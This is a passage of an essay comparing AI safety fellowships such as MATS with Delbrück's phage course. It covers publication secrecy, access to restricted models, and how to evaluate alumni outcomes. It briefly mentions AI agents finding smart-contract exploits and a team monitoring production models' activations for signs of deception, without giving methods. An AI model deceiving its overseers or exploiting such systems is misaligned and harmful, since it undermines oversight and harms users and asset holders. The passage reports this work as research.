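Researchers can publish some of what they learn from dangerous work. Anthropic's fellows built AI agents that found weaknesses worth $4.6 million in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital money, as well as two previously unknown flaws. Anthropic announced that profitable attacks by AI agents were now feasible, which is useful to defenders. Detailed instructions for attacking an unrepaired contract would be more useful to thieves. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, treats findings, methods and models as things that laboratories have to decide how widely to share. A fellowship can likewise release a finding while withholding the method.

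### Results with commercial value

Alignment research can improve a product, as training on human feedback did, so a company could have a commercial reason to keep a fellow's method to itself. No fellowship appears to have reported withholding a method, but a company that did so would have little reason to announce it.

Asymmetric Security, which responds to real cyberattacks, is a clearer example involving data. It offered MATS fellows the chance to build benchmarks from its incidents. According to MATS's *Asymmetric Security*, the organisation holds data that are not public. Its clients presumably expect it to keep their records private, and its competitors lack those records.

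If the company released a finished benchmark, anyone could run it, but outsiders could not check how well the tasks matched the original attacks. Later fellows could build more tasks only if the company took part again.

Commercial secrecy is particularly awkward in a mixed cohort. A fellow with a mentor at Anthropic may sit beside one with a mentor at OpenAI, and either may soon apply for a job at the other's mentor's company. If a result is confidential because it could be misused, both fellows can sign an agreement and discuss it, but if it is confidential for competitive reasons, the company may specifically want to keep it from the other fellow.

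The two concerns also last for different periods. A training method may lose most of its commercial value within a year as competitors find something similar, while a way to evade DNA screening remains dangerous until someone fixes the screening. Keeping information secret for a fixed period of, say, six months is therefore reasonable when the concern is commercial, but could be reckless when the information is dangerous.

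A company can restrict access to a model both to prevent misuse and to make money. According to *Structured Access for Third Party Research*, offering a model only through an online interface makes misuse easier to prevent and the model easier to commercialise. A presentation in the National Academies' *Disseminating biological AI models* warns that mixing commercial interests with biosecurity worsens risk assessments. A mentor whose employer sells a safeguard should therefore not decide alone whether a result about that safeguard is too dangerous to publish.

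### Results from a model others cannot use

A fellow may be free to publish everything and still leave readers unable to repeat the experiment. Jack Lindsey, a MATS mentor, leads a team at Anthropic that monitors the internal activity of the company's production models for signs of deception. Customers can see these models' answers but not their activations. If a fellow found a warning sign in the activations, other fellows could discuss it and look for it in an open model. If they didn't find it, they wouldn't know whether the original finding was wrong or the models were different. The next cohort would have the same problem, and Anthropic might have retired the original model by then.

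Companies have partly avoided this by keeping fellows away from internal systems. Anthropic originally required every project to use open-source models or public APIs, the online services that let customers' programs use a model. It later changed the requirement to "primarily" using them, which allows exceptions. OpenAI gives its fellows API credits but no access to internal systems. MATS does not appear to publish a general rule on unreleased models. Its description of the Anthropic stream mentions shared infrastructure but doesn't specify which models fellows can use.

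Restricting fellows to public models makes their work easier to repeat. A new cohort can start with the AuditBench models, for example. But fellows then can't examine the systems that companies use only internally, which may be more capable.

Four MATS fellows, including Charnock and Moreno, studied what developers should disclose about such systems, which they increasingly use to automate AI research with little outside oversight. The fellows could work out what information outsiders need, but only the developers can provide it.

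### How an organiser can protect sharing

Organisers should publish each stream's terms before applicants rank the streams. Applicants need to know who may hear about their results, who can delay publication and for how long. Writing this down for 40 streams would take 80 hours, at two hours a stream. Some mentors might withdraw, but that is better than a fellow discovering in the tenth week that she can't show her work to an employer.

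The organiser also has to decide how many people may know about dangerous results. If each of n people independently has a probability p of revealing a secret, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| People who know | If p is 0.1% | If p is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 15 | 1.5% | 14% |
| 120 | 11% | 70% |

A single agreement for the whole cohort would let everyone talk freely, but it would protect serious secrets poorly. For moderately sensitive work, a group of up to 15 drawn from several streams is a reasonable compromise. It gives fellows some critics besides their own mentor. The most dangerous details should stay with the few people who need them, even though those details will then get less criticism.

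Each fellow with a restricted project could also prepare a public version, using an open model or harmless data. The penicillin note did something similar for the aerosol research. Two weeks on this, a sixth of a twelve-week programme, would cost $3,200 in stipend at MATS or $7,700 at the rate in Anthropic's earlier call for applicants. The fellow could then present the public version at the symposium, and others could repeat the experiment.

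Reviews before publication need a deadline and a reviewer who does not work for the mentor's employer. If ten projects in a cohort each needed four hours of review, the programme would need 40 hours of specialist time. A two-week deadline would prevent a result from staying unpublished just because nobody had read it. The reviewer should be able to extend the deadline for a dangerous result, but only with a written reason and a date for another review.

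Before the next cohort can start from restricted work, the programme has to store it and decide who may see it. The National Academies presentation rates the access controls on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, as quite good. It also mentions Synapse, which supports organisations, and Zenodo, which allows restricted records but lacks some useful features. Openly released work needs little upkeep, but many forms of controlled access need someone to maintain them. At two hours a week, maintenance would take about 100 hours a year, and the programme would have to keep paying for it after the original fellows had left.

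When only a company can run a model, one of its employees could run other fellows' tests on it and return the results. Cold Spring Harbor did something similar for makers of nebulisers, devices that turn medicine into mist. Each maker insisted that its own was best, and the laboratory judged them by measuring their droplets. A company could spare an employee for a day per test for a few important results, but not for every project. Outsiders would still have to trust the company to run the tests properly.

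Most fellows' work is neither dangerous nor secret, and they may keep quiet about it simply because they fear that someone else will publish first. A programme could keep a dated log of unfinished results, open to the whole cohort, and require anyone who builds on an entry to offer its author a share of the credit. If each of 120 fellows spent ten minutes a week on the log, it would take 240 hours in total over twelve weeks. Research managers would also have to settle some arguments over credit. Fellows could then describe a half-finished experiment without the indifference to priority that Delbrück wanted.

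## Judging whether a programme built its field

About 130 students took the first ten phage courses, from 1945 to 1954, and at least 30 of them (23%) became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists. William Hayes gave this count in his 1982 Royal Society memoir of Delbrück. He did not name the 30, say when they were counted or explain what made a person "recognised". Hayes was a bacterial geneticist himself, so he may have relied on his own knowledge of who was well known in the field.

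He concluded only that the course must at least have confirmed the students' interest. Some already had a strong interest. Vernon Bryson, for example, may well be one of the 30, but he was on the laboratory's staff before he took the course.

### How much the course caused

Other people entered the field without taking the course. In 1949 the Delbrücks were expecting a child and stayed in Pasadena, where Delbrück was now a professor at the California Institute of Technology. Two newcomers, Ole Maaløe from Copenhagen and the physicist Jean Weigle from Geneva, learned phage research in his laboratory. Maaløe took it home to Denmark, and Weigle eventually resigned his professorship to work in California.

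The contents list of *Phage and The Origins of Molecular Biology* (1966), edited by Cairns, Stent and Watson, is a rough guide to how many leading figures had taken the course. Of the 34 people who wrote its 33 essays, at least five had done so (Rollin Hotchkiss, Herman Kalckar, Aaron Novick, Seymour Benzer and Niccolò Visconti), and others probably had too. But Luria, Hershey, Ellis and Anderson were studying phages before the course existed, and the French microbiologist André Lwoff never took it.

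The editors compiled the book for Delbrück's sixtieth birthday, to honour him and to record the phage group's history while people still remembered it. Cold Spring Harbor, which Cairns then directed, published it. Hayes contributed an essay and cited the book repeatedly in his memoir. *William C. Summers, The American Phage Group* (Arun, 2024), a review of the biologist and historian's book, describes this and several other popular histories as tributes to individuals. Such books, like the insiders' praise of the course, cannot show what would have happened without the course.

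Money may also explain the field's growth. Creager (2010) points out in *The paradox of the phage group* that phages are viruses, and charities fighting polio and cancer funded virus research before the US government supported basic biomedical research on a large scale. Ellis started his phage project to study viruses in cancer, and the polio charity later funded Delbrück's phage work in California. The course may have influenced who took up phage research, while the charities' money had more effect on how many people could afford to do it.

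Delbrück's later work on *Phycomyces*, a fungus that grows towards light, provides a partial comparison. After leaving phages, he again gathered a group of mainly physicists and brought them to Cold Spring Harbor in the summer. He led or joined eight workshops there from the mid-1960s, each about two months long, and more than 100 people took part. According to Hayes, nobody had yet made a major breakthrough in explaining how the fungus turns a signal from its surroundings into a response.

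The founder and the place were the same as before, but the organism was much less convenient. Its sexual cycle takes several months, while T2 bursts a bacterium in 21 minutes. The question may also have been harder, since researchers using other organisms had not answered it either. The format of the phage course alone is therefore not enough reason to expect a field to form.

### What other groups contributed

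Some of the course's main techniques were older than the phage group. In *From plaques to pocks*, Sankaran (2026) traces plaque counting to Félix d'Hérelle, who reported his discovery of phages in 1917, and to Macfarlane Burnet, who refined the method in the late 1920s and confirmed that phages multiply in steps. Burnet had learned about phages from d'Hérelle's publications. In the 1930s he adapted the technique to influenza by growing the virus in fertilised eggs and counting the spots it made on their membranes. The adapted technique was crucial to the first successful influenza vaccines. A useful method can evidently spread far without a course, though Burnet took years to master what Delbrück's students practised in three weeks.

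Other laboratories built large parts of molecular biology with different tools. Olby's *The Molecular Revolution in Biology* (1990) begins the story in the 1930s. In 1938, Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation used the name "molecular biology" for a broad research programme, and W. T. Astbury in Leeds was already using X-rays to work out the structures of proteins. Rheinberger's *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* (2012) describes the field after the Second World War as a network that included Delbrück's circle and centres in Cambridge, Paris, Geneva and Brussels. Many of the main discoveries came from collaboration between people from different centres. James Watson, for example, came from the phage group and worked out the structure of DNA with Francis Crick in Cambridge.

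Researchers in Paris also studied lysogeny, which the phage group had set aside. In lysogeny, a phage lies dormant in a bacterium, which passes the phage's genes to its descendants. The phage may later become active, multiply and burst the bacterium. Students who kept to the phage treaty were unlikely to come across lysogeny, because the T phages normally burst the bacteria they infect. According to Arun, Summers writes that the group excluded lysogeny because it interfered with their plans for molecular biology.

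Lwoff had met Delbrück and his circle at Cold Spring Harbor in 1946 and found the atmosphere stimulating, but he was interested in other things. He began work on lysogeny at the Pasteur Institute around 1949. Hayes's count could not show that the phage group had neglected lysogeny, because it would include a student who spent a whole career on T phages as a success and leave Lwoff out.

Summers nevertheless ends his book by treating the phage group as a model of how scientists form a discipline. Arun admires the book but thinks its subtitle, *The Founders of Molecular Biology*, may undermine Summers's own argument that no single group founded the field. Gunther Stent, a member of the group, made a smaller claim, which Hayes quotes, that the group's really important achievement was to bring new standards of experimental design, logic and data evaluation into microbial genetics, and so to settle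 disputes that had lasted ten years or more. The course could plausibly have contributed to that, because it taught those standards to outsiders every summer, but it is much harder to credit a three-week course with founding molecular biology.

### Two surveys of MATS alumni

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes about their careers. Seventy-two people, or 46%, answered, and 78% of them (about 56 people) were working on alignment. Because MATS published the response rate, a reader can work out that there were about 157 alumni, of whom about 85 did not answer, and judge how much the missing answers might matter.

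| Assumption about the 85 who did not answer | Total working on alignment | Share of 157 alumni |
|---|---|---|
| None worked on alignment | 56 | 36% |
| Half as likely as respondents | 89 | 57% |
| As likely as respondents | 122 | 78% |
| All worked on alignment | 141 | 90% |

The lowest and highest figures are 54 percentage points apart, the share of alumni who did not answer. MATS could have narrowed the range by looking up those 85 people on LinkedIn and in lists of publications, which would have taken about 14 hours at ten minutes a person.

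In the survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. It would be better to report the two answers separately, because "possibly" rules out very little. A founder of Timaeus, one of the organisations that alumni started, gave a more useful reply. The founder thought that something like its research agenda would probably have appeared without MATS, but more than a year later.

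In its 2025 survey of 123 alumni, MATS counted 32 mentions of research or technical skill, 30 of a stronger résumé and 24 of professional connections. Yet in its summary, MATS ranks connections and résumés at the top and says alumni named skill less often. That is right only if résumés, connections and references from mentors are counted as a single group, which has 75 mentions in total.

Respondents to the 2024 survey valued their peers more, with 82% rating them as the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. In addition, 63% had met a research collaborator. MATS asked different questions in the two years, so later fellows did not necessarily get less from their peers.

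The 2025 results also include a column headed "frontier lab", which can't be used as evidence until MATS defines it. Of the 106 respondents the percentages cover, about 86 (81%) are in this column and about 101 (95%) are in the column for AI safety organisations, so at least 81 must be in both. All 18 respondents from the latest cohort are in the "frontier lab" column. That would be very surprising if the column meant a current job at a company such as OpenAI, because in its review of the spring 2024 extension MATS had found no clear case of a fellow who planned to join a frontier laboratory and succeeded.

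In its call for applicants for summer 2026, MATS stated that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded a start-up in the field. In another version of the call, MATS limited both figures to people who had finished before 2025, which is sensible because recent fellows have had little time to find a job. The 10% refers to people, and several founders often share one start-up, so 20 founders among 200 alumni might have started only eight or ten organisations.

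The 80% depends a lot on what counts as working in the field. MATS reported that 61% of the fellows from the spring 2024 extension were working full-time on AI safety within five months, while 17% had not found employment. A third were doing independent research, 22% were studying for doctorates and 6% worked at technical safety organisations. Those shares add up to 61%, so MATS apparently counted the independent researchers and doctoral students as full-time. Counting only jobs at technical safety organisations would have given 6%. The percentages fit a group of 18, in which 6% is one person.

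### Why 23% and 80% are not comparable

The headline figure for MATS is more than three times the one for the phage course, but the two aren't directly comparable as measures of field-building. Hayes counted people who had earned a reputation, in a memoir he published 28 to 37 years after they took a three-week course. MATS counts people working in the field, some of them little more than a year after a programme of at least twelve weeks.

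The two tests could give different answers for the same person. Phyllis Margaretten spent the rest of the summer of 1945 studying a new phage, so a survey that August would have counted her as working in the field. Hayes would have included her only if she later became well known for phage research. Nobody appears to have counted how many MATS alumni are recognised alignment researchers, and it is too early to judge most of them.

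Participants in the two programmes also had different aims. Stuart Mudd, already a professor of bacteriology, could use phage methods without giving up his subject. A student who applied them to animal viruses might have used the course very well and still not been included in Hayes's count. Many MATS applicants already want a career in AI safety, and MATS made offers to only 5.7% of applicants in summer 2026. The field also has employers ready to hire fellows, including Anthropic, which has hired over a third of its own past fellows.

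### The missing comparison group

Even if both programmes used the same test, the percentages would not show what either had caused. Suppose 80 of 100 fellows work in the field afterwards, but 50 of them would have done so anyway. The programme has then brought in 30 people. If employers would have filled 20 of those 30 jobs with someone equally good, the field has gained the work of 10. If the programme also helped the other 50 start six months sooner, the field gained another 25 years of work in total.

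In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA, PIBBSS and the Anthropic fellowship. None had published results for rejected applicants or any other comparison group. Two had reported a response rate for the survey they based their claims on, and none had chosen its measures of success before a cohort began. Thomas-Walters specialises in evaluation and has no stake in any of the programmes.

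Thomas-Walters suspects that many MATS fellows would have entered the field anyway, because 30% of the early alumni would have come without a stipend. Fellows' own guesses are mixed. MATS asked its winter 2023–24 cohort what they might have done instead, allowing more than one answer, and 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor, while 21% mentioned a job at a technology company outside alignment.

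Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, replied to the audit that the programme mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. That is a reasonable aim, but MATS would still need a comparison group to show how long similar people take without the programme. Kidd added that Coefficient Giving, one of MATS's funders, had carried out several detailed studies of the programme's impact but never published them. Another reader pointed out that employers save time by recruiting people whom a fellowship has already screened. Thomas-Walters agreed and suggested asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person.

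### Following the people who just missed

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed. The two groups should have similar abilities, so a later difference in their careers would probably come from the programme. Most programmes already hold the application scores, and staff could look up applicants' later careers on public profiles. They would need applicants' consent or another documented legal basis to use the scores this way.

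For summer 2026, the score that determined which applicants reached the mentors at MATS would be a poor cutoff for judging the programme. MATS found that mentors ranked almost nobody from the lowest-scoring tenths of the applicants they received, so people just above and just below the line nearly all ended up outside the programme, and comparing them would show nothing about its effects. The waiting list is more useful, because mentors had thought all 63 people on it worth ranking.

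MATS could compare them with the 63 lowest-ranked people who received offers. Suppose that 18 months later 80% of those with offers and 60% of those on the waiting list work in the field. The standard error of the 20-point difference is

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 63 + 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 63) = 0.08, or 8 points.

The true difference could then plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 36 points. Four cohorts of the same size would halve the standard error and narrow the range to 12–28 points.

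Some people on the waiting list will later get a place, apply again or join another fellowship. The comparison would then measure how much MATS adds beyond an applicant's next best option, which may be what a funder most wants to know. Kidd has suggested that the right comparison is with junior researchers who get their own funding and move to a research hub in the hope of finding a mentor.

Several readers of the audit objected that a few outstanding people may account for most of a programme's impact, and that such people are rarely near the cutoff. One of them, who works with ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, said that a course for 15 is mostly for the best three. Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Lwoff, who did important work without the phage course, fits that answer. Visconti fits the objection, having gone from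 student to Delbrück's co-author in a year, and might never have joined the phage group without the course. A study of applicants who narrowly missed a place would therefore be good evidence on whether to pay for ten more places, but only weak evidence on whether the programme should exist.

A lottery would give a cleaner comparison. Kidd objects that mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing their fellows, and that selecting slightly worse ones would waste their time. But a mentor who can't decide between two applicants could toss a coin. If 20 mentors in each cohort did this, three cohorts a year would produce 60 matched pairs annually, and no mentor would have to take someone they didn't want.

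### Measures that would suit both programmes

A historian could test both programmes by checking whether each participant was still publishing in the field ten years later. For the phage course, this would mean looking up about 130 names, which would take about 65 hours at half an hour each. The test can't be applied to the fellows from MATS's summer 2022 programme until 2032. The phage course was full in 1946 and 1947, so if the laboratory turned applicants away and kept their letters, those applicants could serve as a comparison group.

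Careers are only part of what makes a field, and an organiser could add measures of whether people use and check one another's work.

| Measure | Phage course | Alignment fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Methods still in use | Former students' laboratories that used the course's methods ten years later | Outside teams that used a fellow's method or models in the past year |
| Work across groups | New collaborations between classmates from different institutions | New collaborations between fellows from different streams |
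| Results repeated by others | Findings that another laboratory confirmed or overturned | The same, for a random sample of projects |
| Rejected applicants | Anyone turned away when the course was full | The waiting list, followed for as long as the fellows |

Counting methods takes some care. Biologists still count phages much as d'Hérelle did, but the course deserves credit only for people who learned the technique from it or from its students. In alignment, a method that people still use after five years would be impressive, although dropping one for something better is not a failure. The organiser should ask users where they learned a method and, if they have stopped using it, why.

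Repeated results take more work to count but are harder to inflate. In 1946 Hershey independently reported the same exchange of hereditary traits between phages that Delbrück and his assistant had found, which gave other researchers more reason to believe it than either report alone. Two years after a symposium, a fellowship could pick 20 projects at random and pay someone to spend a day on each, looking for attempts to repeat the main result. Failed attempts, like Doermann's in 1945, should count too. If nobody has tried to repeat any of the 20, the fellows may not share much of a field, even if they all have good jobs.

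Phage workers in 1950 might have done well on all these measures while neglecting lysogeny. To guard against this, an organiser could pay three or four researchers from outside the programme every few years to list the important questions its alumni ignore, as Lwoff could have done for the phage workers.
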